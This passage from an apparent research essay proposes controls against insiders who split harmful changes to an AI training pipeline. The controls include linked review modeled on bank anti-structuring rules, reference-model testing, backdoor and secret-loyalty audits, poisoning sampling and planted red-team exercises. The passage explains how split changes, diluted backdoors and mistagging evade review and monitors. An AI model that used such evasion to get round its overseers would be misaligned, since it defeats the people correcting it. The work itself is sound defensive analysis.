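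The audits might still improve reviews that nobody audits, because an approver who may later have to explain a decision has a reason to read the change. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully.

### A review form

The company can ask five questions about changes that affect a safeguard and keep the answers with the approval. The example below is the shortened safety test from the four-part split, with invented details.

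| Question | Example answer | How the reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the change for? | To save computing time by cutting the test from 2,000 questions to 400 | Look up what the test costs and who first asked for the cut |
| Which safeguard could it affect? | The test of the model's refusals before release | Ask which other safeguards rely on this one |
| Which other changes is it related to? | The looser data filter, approved in March | Search for recent changes to the same safeguard by anyone |
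| How should the model's behavior or scores change? | The scores of past models should stay within two points | Run both versions of the test on those models |
| Who would benefit if the reason given is false? | Anyone who wants a model with weaker refusals to pass | Find out whether the people who asked for this also asked for the filter change |

The author answers the first four questions and the reviewer answers the last. The fourth answer is the hardest to fake because it is a prediction that testers can compare with the result. An honest author who is wrong about the effect will also find out before the release.

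Reviewers may feel that the fifth question asks them to accuse a colleague. The question is easier to answer if they describe what someone could gain without naming anyone. They will probably still write "nobody" if the change's author can read the answer, so the company should send the answer only to the people who compare changes across teams.

The form may not make reviewers better at spotting problems, since the checklists in *Less is More* gave no benefit beyond a simple instruction. Those checklists asked people to mark each item yes, no or irrelevant, while this form asks for facts that someone else can check later. That difference may not matter to a tired reviewer. The form is more dependable as a record, because a later investigator can see what each approver believed at the time.

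If the form takes ten minutes to fill in and 60 of the week's 500 changes affect a safeguard, using it only for those 60 takes ten hours a week. Using it for all 500 would take more than 80 hours, and people would soon start pasting in old answers. Some will do that anyway, so an auditor should regularly search the forms for identical text.

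## Linking changes across people, teams and time

The answers on a review form help only if somebody compares them with the answers on other forms. Linked review means making that comparison and judging related changes together. US banks have treated related cash deposits in a similar way since 1987, because customers had learned to split deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

### Adding up cash

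US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government since 1972. A customer with $18,000 could once avoid a report by depositing half in the morning and half in the afternoon. According to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury closed this gap in 1987 by telling banks to add such transactions together.

Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat cash transactions as one if it knows they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day, even at different branches. If a man sends three friends to deposit $4,000 each for him on the same day, and the bank knows the deposits are for him, it must file a report.

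GAO distinguishes the conductor, who hands over the cash, from the beneficiary, the person it is for. In a training pipeline, the conductor would be the author of a change, and whoever requested it would be closest to a beneficiary. A company that groups changes only by author will miss an insider who gets honest colleagues to propose the changes.

The same-day limit leaves another gap because a customer can deposit $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), explains that banks need not add these deposits together. But if the customer is trying to avoid a report, the deposits are still structuring, which is a crime. Banks need systems that can detect the pattern. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, anyone who structures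 transactions or helps to do so can get up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

A bank cannot tell a customer's purpose from the amounts alone. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of US bank regulators, gives the same two $9,900 deposits as an example of activity that a bank should not assume is structuring. The bank should first look at the customer and the account's history. Reviewers who link changes need the same restraint, because two changes to one safeguard justify a closer look but are very weak evidence of a plot.

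A bank also has to add up only the transactions it knows about. GAO found that some banks identify the person making every cash transaction, one large bank starts at $500, and three others do not collect this information below $10,000. Casinos have less room to claim ignorance. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a casino counts as knowing about transactions if any employee learns of them at work, including by examining the casino's records. This is a good standard for an AI company. If the testing team knows that a filter has changed, the person who approves the next change should know it too.

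### What the cash reports achieve

Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 percent of them through the government's main portal. One large bank described combined reports that listed more than 750 parties. Investigators said that such large reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace.

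The outdated $10,000 limit adds to the volume of reports. That amount in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that adjusting the limit for inflation would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports in each year since 2014. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that the limit still stood in July 2026, although Treasury officials might raise it.

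The IRS, the US tax agency, says that the main subject appeared in cash reports in nearly 67 percent of its criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations began with a cash report or any other filing under the same law. The reports therefore seem more useful for investigating a known suspect than for finding a new one. Even the 67 percent may overstate their value, because people who handle a lot of cash will appear in them whether or not the reports help. A central record of changes to an AI model might also be most useful after a colleague has reported something odd.

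### Splitting a purchase

US government buyers may use simpler procedures for small purchases. The limit for the simplest procedures rose from $10,000 to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2025). An office that needs 40 laptops at $1,000 each could stay under the limit by ordering ten at a time. The Defense Acquisition University's guide, *Contracting Cone*, states that requirements "cannot be split to stay under the threshold."

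The requirement here is the 40 laptops, so it doesn't matter whether one official or four place the orders. This rule is closer to what an AI company needs than the banking rule, which starts from a person. Linked review starts from a safeguard instead of a requirement, and the reviewer adds up everything that could weaken that safeguard.

Federal purchasing rules have traditionally forbidden officials to divide a purchase merely to get under a limit, which gives an official with any other plausible reason a defense. An insider who splits a change will likewise have a plausible reason for each part. A company should therefore require changes to be reviewed together whenever several of them could weaken the same safeguard, whatever the intent behind them. Such a review doesn't require the proof of intent that courts need before sending someone to prison.

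### Monitoring requests to AI services

AI services can monitor user requests with a stateless monitor, which evaluates each request on its own, or a stateful monitor, which also uses earlier requests to assess the purpose of the whole series. A stateful monitor's memory usually covers one conversation or account, so a user can weaken the monitoring by spreading requests across several accounts or by putting unrelated requests between them.

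Anthropic has already seen coordinated attempts to use its systems for espionage, and it says that stopping them takes more than blocking individual outputs. This is a practical reason to look beyond single accounts. In linked review, reviewers similarly look beyond single employees by grouping changes by safeguard as well as by person.

### Linked review step by step

1. Record every change in one place, whether it affects data, code, settings, tests or thresholds. The record should include who asked for the change, who wrote it, who approved it, and any version that a reviewer rejected.
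2. Tag each change with every safeguard it could affect.
3. Group the changes by safeguard, by dataset lineage (where a dataset came from and what was made from it), by training run, and by the people involved.
4. Have a reviewer or an AI model judge what each group would do if all its changes took effect together.
5. Reopen an earlier approval when a later change removes something its approver was counting on.

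The company needs several ways of grouping because each misses something.

| Grouping | What it brings together | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Everything that could affect, say, refusals of medical requests | A change that nobody expected to matter |
| Dataset lineage | A filter and all the data that passed through it | Changes to tests and thresholds |
| Training run | The inputs and tests for one run | Changes that take effect over two or more runs |
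| People | Changes in which the same few names recur | Insiders who work through honest colleagues |

Grouping changes by training run overlaps with the launch approver's check of the run manifest against the approved reference. But that check happens just before training starts, when everyone is keen to begin. Linked review can start months earlier, as soon as someone proposes a second change to the same safeguard.

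For the fourth step, the reviewer can rewrite the group as one proposal. Few people would approve the four-part example without asking questions if it read, "Loosen the filter, add a dataset that the old filter would have cut, shorten the test that might show the damage, and lower the pass mark."

An AI model could write these summaries for hundreds of groups of changes and leave the decision to a person. It should examine the changes before it reads the explanations submitted with them, because an insider can write anything in an explanation. The insider might also hide text in a change to influence the model, so a person should occasionally review a group without the model's summary.

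The fifth step, the least familiar, relies on the notes in which approvers say what they were counting on. When the testers propose shortening the safety test, the system finds the filter approver's note and prompts her to say whether she would still approve the filter. If she would not, the company has to restore the old filter or keep the full test, and the testers can't shorten the test until the company has decided.

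This need not take much time. If approvers list two such assumptions for each of 200 changes a month, and later changes affect one assumption in 20, the company has to reopen 20 approvals. At half an hour each, that is ten hours of work a month. The notes have to name a particular filter, test or threshold. A note such as "the rest of the pipeline works as it does today" would make the system unworkable, because almost every later change would reopen that approval.

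Sometimes the objection comes after the model has already trained on the data. Testers can still use the approver's note to decide what to look for when they compare the new model's behavior with the old one's.

### How many alerts to expect

The simplest automatic method compares changes two at a time. With *n* changes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 changes a month make about 50 million. A model that wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000 would produce about 5,000 false alerts a month. If each alert took an hour to check, the work would take about 30 people full time.

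If the company compares only the 200 changes that could affect a safeguard, there are 19,900 pairs and about two false alerts.

A patient insider will spread the parts of a split change over more than one month. Comparing each month's 200 changes with each other and with the 600 from the previous three months produces 139,900 pairs and about 14 false alerts, which is still manageable. Doing the same for all 10,000 monthly changes would produce about 35,000 false alerts.

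Splitting a change helps the insider when reviewers see each part alone, but it gives a model that compares parts in pairs more chances to detect the harm. A change in four parts contains six pairs, and one in five parts contains ten. If the model detects each harmful pair 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will detect at least one of six such pairs about 88 percent of the time.

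That figure is too optimistic, because some of the six pairs may look harmless. In the four-part example, the new dataset has little obvious connection with the lower release threshold. The chance of detection falls to 51 percent if only two pairs look suspicious: the looser filter with the new dataset, and the shorter test with the lower threshold. A good cover story may also fool the model about both pairs.

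Some combinations of changes do harm only when all the parts are present, and a company cannot check every possible combination. Two hundred changes can form almost 65 million sets of four. The company can avoid this problem by reviewing all the changes under each safeguard together. If the 200 changes fall under ten safeguards, it needs ten joint reviews a month, plus time for alerts about pairs.

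The false-alarm rate is invented and probably too low for the shorter list. Most pairs among the 10,000 changes are unrelated, so a model can dismiss them easily. The 200 changes on the shorter list were chosen because they affect safeguards, so many of them will look related. If the model wrongly flags one pair in 200, it will raise about 100 false alarms instead of two.

### When the tags are wrong

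Reducing 10,000 changes to 200 means that nobody compares the other 9,800 with anything. The method therefore depends heavily on the tags.

Honest tagging mistakes do limited damage. If taggers miss a tenth of the changes that matter, they will tag every part of a change split into four only about 66 percent of the time, but they will tag at least two parts more than 99 percent of the time, which gives the reviewer some chance of noticing a connection.

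An insider who assigns his own tags can leave them off every part, and then the system has no pairs to compare. Spot checks are a poor remedy, because a random sample of 200 of the 9,800 untagged changes will include at least one of the four parts only about 8 percent of the time.

A company should automatically tag every edit to a filter, reward, safety test or release threshold, whether or not its author thinks it matters. New datasets and training code are harder to tag automatically, so a model could read each untagged change and suggest tags. This takes much less compute than comparing pairs of changes because the model reads each change only once. If it wrongly tags 1 percent of the 9,800 untagged changes, the number of tagged changes grows from 200 to 298 and the expected false alerts rise from two to about four. The company can therefore err toward tagging too many changes, and should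 require a second person's agreement before anyone removes a tag.

No tagger can recognize every change that matters. For example, a sensible person would not have tagged the lists of numbers in the subliminal learning experiments as affecting a safeguard. Grouping changes by lineage gives some protection, because the record would at least show which model produced the numbers.

### Where the comparison with accounts fails

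An employer has several advantages over an AI service that monitors its customers. It knows who its employees are, can ask them what they were doing, and has their earlier drafts. It can also hold a change for a week, whereas customers expect an answer within seconds.

Honest engineers also often have to make related changes. A team that wants better medical answers may have to loosen a filter, add data, revise a test and adjust a threshold, all within a month. This work looks like the four-part example, and a reviewer has to understand the project to tell the two apart.

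Training effects also don't add up the way cash does. Two changes that each lower a model's refusal rate by one percentage point might together lower it by two points, by nothing, or by 20. Each of Ding's add-on modules was safe alone, but combining them removed refusals, so a company that had added up their separate effects would have expected no harm.

A running total can catch a gradual decline that a limit on each change would miss. Suppose the company accepts any change that lowers the refusal rate by less than half a point, and ten changes each lower it by 0.4 points. All ten pass, and the refusal rate may be four points lower. A one-point limit on the total drop from the approved model would stop the third change. However, 0.4 points is about the size of the random error when testers compare two models on 2,000 questions, so measuring the current model directly against the approved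 one is more reliable than adding up ten separate differences.

Another weakness is that insiders may maintain the linking system. Unlike a bank customer, who cannot normally edit the bank's records, an engineer might be able to delete an entry, change a tag, or raise the score that triggers an alert. The people who run the system should therefore have no power to alter the training pipeline. Any change to the system should need two approvals and be recorded in a log that the system's maintainers cannot edit.

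Traces of coordination may also be harder to recognize at an AI company than at a bank. FFIEC notes that money orders people buy elsewhere in small amounts and then bring to a bank may have consecutive numbers, similar handwriting or the same small stamp. A reviewer of training changes might likewise notice that two authors justified their proposals in nearly the same words. Similar wording was probably better evidence of coordination before engineers began asking the same few AI models to write their proposals.

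### Anthropic's central records

Anthropic plans to have records of critical AI development in place by January 1, 2027, as part of what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI would look for concerning behavior by insiders. When Anthropic updated its roadmap on October 19, 2026, it reported on several other goals but gave no progress on this one. The goal is also absent from *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed, changed or retired goals, so outsiders know that the plan still exists but can't tell how much of it works.

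As part of a related project to check which model produced an answer, the company began signing all internal traffic that carries its models' tokens. It reports that the signatures have already caught one rare, harmless fault. This suggests that close monitoring can find unusual errors, but an insider, unlike a technical fault, would try to make changes look normal.

The goal also differs from that of linked review. An engineer who copies files at 3 a.m. may show concerning behavior, but when someone splits a change among honest colleagues, nearly everyone behaves normally and only the combination is worrying. The same records could serve both purposes if they named the affected safeguards and who asked for each change. The public roadmap also does not define "critical". A company that did not count routine test maintenance as critical, and so left it out of its records, could miss two parts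 of the four-part example.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams in some fields, including AI, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have central records by then, and it would need them because the number of pairs of changes grows with the square of the number of changes. If AI agents raised the monthly total from 10,000 changes to 100,000, the 5,000 false alerts would become 500,000.

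### Watching employees

Employees may object to a record that puts everyone under surveillance to catch a very rare saboteur. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a similar complaint about financial reporting. Businesses filed more than 28.7 million reports under US bank secrecy law in fiscal year 2025, and the institute says that most were about people who had simply used a lot of cash.

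A central record could also do harm inside a company. A manager might search it for slow workers, or for the person who complained about a safety problem. Such searches would harm the employee, and they would also seriously harm security if they frightened staff into silence. Tips uncovered more of the frauds in ACFE's survey than any other method, so the company may lose a better way of detecting insiders than the record itself.

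Much of this risk comes from collecting more than linked review needs. Reviewers need the proposals, approvals and changes themselves, most of which a software company already keeps, but not private messages or keystroke counts. The company can forbid managers to use the records in pay decisions. It can also log every search of the records and let someone outside management inspect the log.

Reviewers can also work without names at first. The system can show them that the same person requested two changes without identifying that person, and looking up the name could require two people to agree. This slows investigations, which seems acceptable when most alerts are false.

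Two false alerts a month could involve up to 96 employees a year, nearly all of them innocent, if each alert concerns two changes with different authors and approvers. The first message should therefore be a question about the work, such as whether the filter team knew that the testers planned to shorten their test. Honest colleagues may welcome the question, because three careless edits can damage a model as badly as three malicious ones. Catching such accidents is also the best argument for linked review at a company whose staff are all loyal.

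Monitoring is fairer if employees know about it. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees, including any who are malicious insiders.

### Keeping teams apart

Linked review conflicts with Banerjee and Aarne's advice to divide the filtering stages among separate teams. Anyone who could read all of a central record would see the complete pipeline, including which filters had recently become weaker and which tests the company no longer ran.

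Separation works best against an insider who wants to write harmful examples that get past the filters, because he has to know how the filters work. It does little to stop four people from each weakening a protection they already control.

A company can let reviewers link some changes while keeping some details secret by sharing what a change does but not how it works. For example, the filter team might report only how many planted examples the old and new versions catch. A reviewer looking for linked changes could then see whether the filter has become weaker and connect that with a shortened safety test, without learning how the filter scores text or which examples were planted. This method misses effects that nobody thought to measure.

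The few people who need to see everything should not be able to make changes themselves. The rule that keeps people with access to Sigma 14 data off certain nuclear two-person teams has the same purpose. An AI company could give the reviewers who link changes read-only access and bar them from moving to a job on the training pipeline until after the next full review. These restrictions would make it harder to recruit good engineers for the work.

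These reviewers would also be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service, since any one of them could describe the entire pipeline. An AI model could reduce that risk by reading the whole record and showing each reviewer only the changes behind a particular alert. But anyone who controlled the model could then decide what the reviewers saw.

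## Checking the finished model and testing the controls

A company should test the model even when every approval is in order, because approvers and linking reviewers predict what a set of changes will do, while testers can measure what it did. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment found several problems, including greater susceptibility to harmful system prompts and to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The cause of the failures was unclear at first. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests sabotage, but testing a model can reveal harm from a split change in the same way, because the results do not depend on the reasons anyone gave for the changes.

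### Measuring against the approved model

Testers often compare a new model with the version it replaces, which is a poor way to notice a slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 1,960 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 98 percent, and each update lowers its true refusal rate by half a percentage point, or ten requests.

A score from 2,000 requests is partly luck. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

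√(0.98 × 0.02 / 2,000) ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. A comparison of two models includes the error in both scores, so its standard error is larger, at nearly 0.5 points. A real fall of half a point is therefore about the size of the noise.

| Updates since the approved reference | True refusal rate | Fall since the previous version, in standard errors | Fall since the reference, in standard errors |
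|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 97% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 96.5% | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 95.5% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.6 | 7.7 |

If testers set the alarm at two standard errors, comparing the model with the reference will probably trigger it by the third update. After ten updates, the model refuses 100 fewer requests than the reference did, a difference too large to mistake for chance.

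A comparison with the previous version would raise an alarm for about one update in six at first, and less often later. Over ten updates, the chance of at least one alarm is still roughly 70 percent. But testers who then repeat the test will usually get a pass and will probably attribute the alarm to random variation.

A bigger test would help, because with about 16,000 requests a fall of half a point would be three standard errors. Testers can also reduce the noise by giving both models the same requests and looking at which answers changed.

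The company should keep the approved model itself as the reference, because a stored score can go out of date. If someone has changed the program that decides whether an answer counts as a refusal, a score of 98 percent from last spring isn't comparable to the same score today. Testers can avoid this problem by testing the approved model again alongside the new one.

They should also break the results down by subject. If 100 of the 2,000 requests concern weapons and the model's refusal rate on them drops from 99 percent to 60 percent, the overall refusal rate falls by only about two points.

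### Who may move the reference and who owns the test

The reference sometimes has to change. A company may decide, with good reason, that its model refuses too many harmless questions about medicines, and the next approved model will then score differently. But if a manager reset the reference after each of the ten updates in the example, testers would see only ten small falls, not the total fall of five points.

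Besides the pipeline-wide review it already requires, any reset of the reference should need approval from two people who neither train models nor answer for release dates. They should record how large a drop they are accepting and why. Small drops can add up even when each reset is careful, since five resets that each accept a one-point drop lose five points. The company should therefore keep its old references and continue testing against the earliest one that is still a sensible comparison.

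The test questions need separate owners because anyone who can both train the model and see the questions can teach it to pass. Questions can also get into the training data by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had Claude review the company's risk assessment. Claude wrote that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

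A second, hidden set of requests gives some protection. If a model refuses 98 percent of the 2,000 familiar requests but only 93 percent of 500 hidden ones, the gap is about four standard errors. The hidden requests might be harder, so testers should also give them to the approved model.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman make a related argument about the US government. They think the executive branch has little incentive to test AI models for loyalty to itself, and they want Congress to set up an evaluator outside that branch. A company would make the equivalent mistake if it put the release manager in charge of the release test.

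### What tests of behavior miss

Comparing the model with the reference detects a decline that shows up in ordinary answers, but a backdoored model could match the reference on every score because its harmful behavior appears only under a rare condition. If that condition arises in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 2,000 typical requests has about a 2 percent chance of including it. A larger test hardly helps when the condition is a phrase that nobody would think to type.

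Auditors therefore search more widely than a fixed test does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

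The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue.

One planted behavior made the model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, while it behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Auditors can therefore sometimes find the condition that triggers a behavior without having to guess it.

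Auditors had much less success in a study of secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) examined models of three sizes that favored one politician, in harmful ways, under a narrow condition. The behavior appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the condition. Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed black-box methods, which use only the model's answers, and found nothing unless they told the auditor which politician to ask about. Revealing the condition alone did not help. Once the auditor knew the politician, the most successful method exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and many of the others still found nothing.

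They then diluted the harmful training examples with more and more ordinary conversations.

| Harmful share of the training data | How often the behavior appeared under its condition | Best fixed method, with the politician known | Harmful examples among those an AI monitor rated most worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

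Dilution left the behavior largely intact, and the audits remained ineffective. However, the models may have been unusually hard to catch because they rarely showed the behavior outside conversations like those in their training. It appeared only three times in 300 automated audits of the diluted models. A loyalty that activated more reliably would be more dangerous but perhaps also easier to detect.

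### Access to the weights and the training data

Banerjee and Aarne expect that auditors who can examine a model's weights will find backdoors that black-box tests miss. The evidence so far is mixed. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, tools that look inside the model did worse overall than the best black-box tools. The tools that look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2 percent to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four points on those with the stronger training against confession. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes ignored useful output or followed a false lead, so part of the problem was how it used the tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might do better.

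An auditor with an approved reference model can compare its weights directly with those of the finished model. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that this comparison identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in small models, but that attackers who knew the method could defeat it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method that doesn't require knowing the trigger, but auditors have yet to compare it with the alternatives.

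Access to the training data looks more useful. The last column of the table comes from a monitor, also Claude Haiku 4.5, that read 100 random conversations from each training set. The samples from the three sets should contain about 12, six and three harmful conversations, so the monitor gave its highest rating to roughly two in five of them. The counts are small, but the fixed audits of the finished models found almost nothing even with the politician's name. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data.

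Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, also emphasizes data records. It describes a company that audits its models, prevents anyone from swapping them, and keeps a tamper-proof record of everything they were trained on. Its author expects that audits without this record will ultimately be insufficient. A company that already uses run manifests has most of the record and should give its auditors access to it.

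### Searching the data by sample or by filter

An attacker may need far less than 3 percent of the data. If 250 harmful documents, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, sit among 10 million, a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000025)^10,000 ≈ 22 percent.

Raising that to 95 percent takes a sample of about 120,000. At 30 seconds each, someone would spend 1,000 hours reading them.

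Readers must also recognize a harmful document when they see one. If they recognize two in five, as the monitor did, the sample has to grow to 300,000 documents. The monitor also gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations in each sample of 100. At that rate, a sample of 300,000 would produce about three correct alarms and 6,000 false ones.

Comparison with the approved reference makes sampling far more practical because reviewers can sample only what was added. In the manifest example, 4,100 conversations entered the run only because one change had relaxed the filter and another had added a dataset. If the 250 harmful documents were among those, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one about 96 percent of the time, and a reviewer can read 50 conversations in a morning. The comparison does not help find harmful documents that were already in the approved data.

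Filters check everything, so they avoid the sampling problem, but they have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that, for a model with five trillion parameters, an attacker would have to plant 287 million tokens if the filter catches 99.9 percent of harmful text, but only 29 million if it catches 99 percent. The estimate assumes that the attacker's documents are no harder to catch than other harmful text, but an insider who knows the filter would try to make them harder to catch.

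For change control, the difference between the two filters matters more than either total. A change that lowers the catch rate by 0.9 points lets the attacker succeed with a tenth of the resources, yet it looks trivial on an approval form.

A test with 100 planted documents would often fail to distinguish a filter that misses 0.1 percent of such documents from one that misses 1 percent, because the weaker filter would catch all 100 about 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 planted documents, the better filter should miss about one and the weaker one about ten, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

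### When a check finds nothing

A clean result can be hard to interpret. By October 2026, Anthropic had retired its routine review of sampled post-training data because it found nothing that existing reviews were missing.

There may have been little wrong with the data, perhaps because Anthropic's other reviewers are good at their jobs. In that case, it was sensible to drop a check that added nothing. But the check may also have failed to detect what was wrong. Its stated aim was to find "egregious inconsistencies" that Claude itself could detect, and a competent insider would avoid those.

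Anthropic's public account does not make clear whether the retired review found the same problems as the existing ones, which would help in judging how many problems remain. If the existing reviews had found 40 problems in the sampled data, and the retired one, working independently, had found 30 of those and no others, few problems of that kind would be likely to remain. If it had found none of the 40, its failure to find anything else would not be evidence that nothing else was there. Even with 30 matches, the reviews could share a weakness that makes them miss the same problems.

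A search can also miss problems because it leaves out the records that contain them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, came across a set of transcripts the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

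Planted examples would help distinguish between the two readings of the retired review. Someone outside the review team could add known violations of Claude's constitution to a copy of the data, some crude and some disguised, and run the review on it. Putting the examples straight into the sample would show how well the review recognizes them, and putting them into the full dataset would also show how often the sample includes them. If the review caught 48 of 50 crude examples but only 3 of 50 disguised ones, its clean results would be good evidence against careless mistakes but almost no evidence against tampering by a skilled insider.

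Anthropic reports that its automated search for jailbreaks matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons with its public bug bounties. The roadmap gives no comparable figure for the data review.

### Planting a split change

A company can test its whole approval system the same way, by having authorized testers submit a harmless but easily recognized split change. For example, the change might make a small model consistently output that the bridge in an invented town is green.

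1. Two people outside the training teams authorize the exercise. Before it begins, they file a sealed description of every part and the names of the testers.
2. Engineers build a replica of the pipeline with a small model and copies of the real filters, tests and approval tools. Nothing in the replica can reach production.
3. The testers divide the change into parts that resemble ordinary work. One adds text about the town, another adjusts a filter that would have removed it, and a third retires the test question about the bridge.
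4. Different testers submit the parts over several weeks, mixed in with copies of real changes from earlier months.
5. Afterwards the organizers tell everyone involved what happened, and delete the model.

The sealed description keeps an insider who is caught by reviewers from passing off the change as a test. If no description is on file, the company knows that the change was not a test.

The organizers should measure whether anyone links the parts, how long it takes, and how many unrelated changes the reviewers wrongly link. Time matters because a link made after six weeks is of little use if the model ships in four. False alarms matter because a team can catch every planted change by flagging everything. The organizers should also record whether testers notice the green bridge in the finished model after reviewers have missed the parts.

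A perfect record proves less than it may seem to. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching every planted change in *n* independent exercises is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound on the miss rate, at 95 percent confidence, of about

3/*n*.

After 30 exercises without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent. A company that ran one exercise a month would need two and a half years to complete 30, and it would need 300 without a miss to lower that upper limit to 1 percent. It could get more trials by planting changes in copies of old change records and having the linking software search them. A computer could run hundreds of these trials in a day, but they would test only the software, not the approvers.

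The bound also applies only to changes like those the testers planted. Testing thirty variations on the green bridge would provide little evidence of how well reviewers catch a change to reward definitions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another, and the effectiveness of change reviews may vary just as much between types of change.

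Forethought suggests a way to make such tests harder over time. The defenders first keep their methods unchanged while the testers look for an attack that beats them. Once they find one, the testers keep using it while the defenders improve their methods. If the defenders still cannot defeat it reliably, the company needs another control, such as keeping the details of its filters from more of its staff.

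Reviewers who know they are working in a replica will probably find more than usual, as people in the *Less is More* experiment did when told to look for security problems. Exercises are therefore likely to overstate how much reviewers normally find. Sending the replica's changes through the reviewers' ordinary queue would reduce this effect. Staff should still know that exercises take place and have agreed to them, unlike the Linux developers in the Minnesota study.

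The exercise should cover the whole system because a split change exploits the gaps between its parts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes tests of how reinforcement learning is monitored. In a revised version, Anthropic clarified that the testers had attacked one key component, not the full system. Testing one component is a reasonable start, but even a component with a perfect score could pass a change that is harmful only in combination with something the component does not check.

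### Proving that the approved model is the one in use

This testing is wasted if someone can replace the model afterwards. An insider could train a second model without safeguards and deploy it in place of the approved one, and would not need to split a change or get past an audit. A Forethought author suspected in January 2026 that the leading AI companies did not reliably prevent this.

Signed checkpoints are the basic defense. After the final tests, the company signs the hash of the approved weights, along with a record of their data, settings and test results. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the weights on the servers with that hash. Ideally, the hardware would enforce this check so that tampered software could not report a false match. The people who run the servers should not hold the signing key.

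Anthropic's inference-verification prototype checks answers from the company's live service. In its original goal, Anthropic mentioned attackers who modify models after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the models serve the attackers. Anthropic first called the technique "provable inference" but dropped the name because there are several ways to get high assurance. It has not published what share of answers the prototype checks.

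That share matters most when the swap is small. If an insider replaced the model on 1 percent of servers and traffic were spread evenly, a check of 300 random answers would include at least one from a replaced model about 95 percent of the time. If the insider replaced the model for only one customer, random checks could miss the swap for months, so the company would have to verify every server or every answer.

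A check on the weights also doesn't cover the instructions that the model receives. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, and the weights would still match. The signed record should therefore include the system prompt and the classifiers around the model. Many companies serve a compressed copy of a model to save computing time. The copy has a different hash and may behave slightly differently, so testers should run the final tests on that copy and sign it separately.

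## When executives or administrators are the insiders

An insider who runs the company may not need to split a change or recruit anyone. A chief executive can order testers to shorten a safety test, and an administrator of the approval system may be able to make it show two approvals that nobody gave. The controls described so far rely on executives and administrators to appoint the approvers, maintain the software and leave the rules unchanged.

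| Power | How its holder could misuse it | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing approvers | Choose people who will not refuse | Two genuine approvals |
| Changing the rules | Remove data filters from the list of things that need approval | A change that needed no approval |
| Declaring an emergency | Make the change now and promise a review later | A permitted exception |
| Administering the approval system | Enter a false approval | Two approvals, at least one of them forged |

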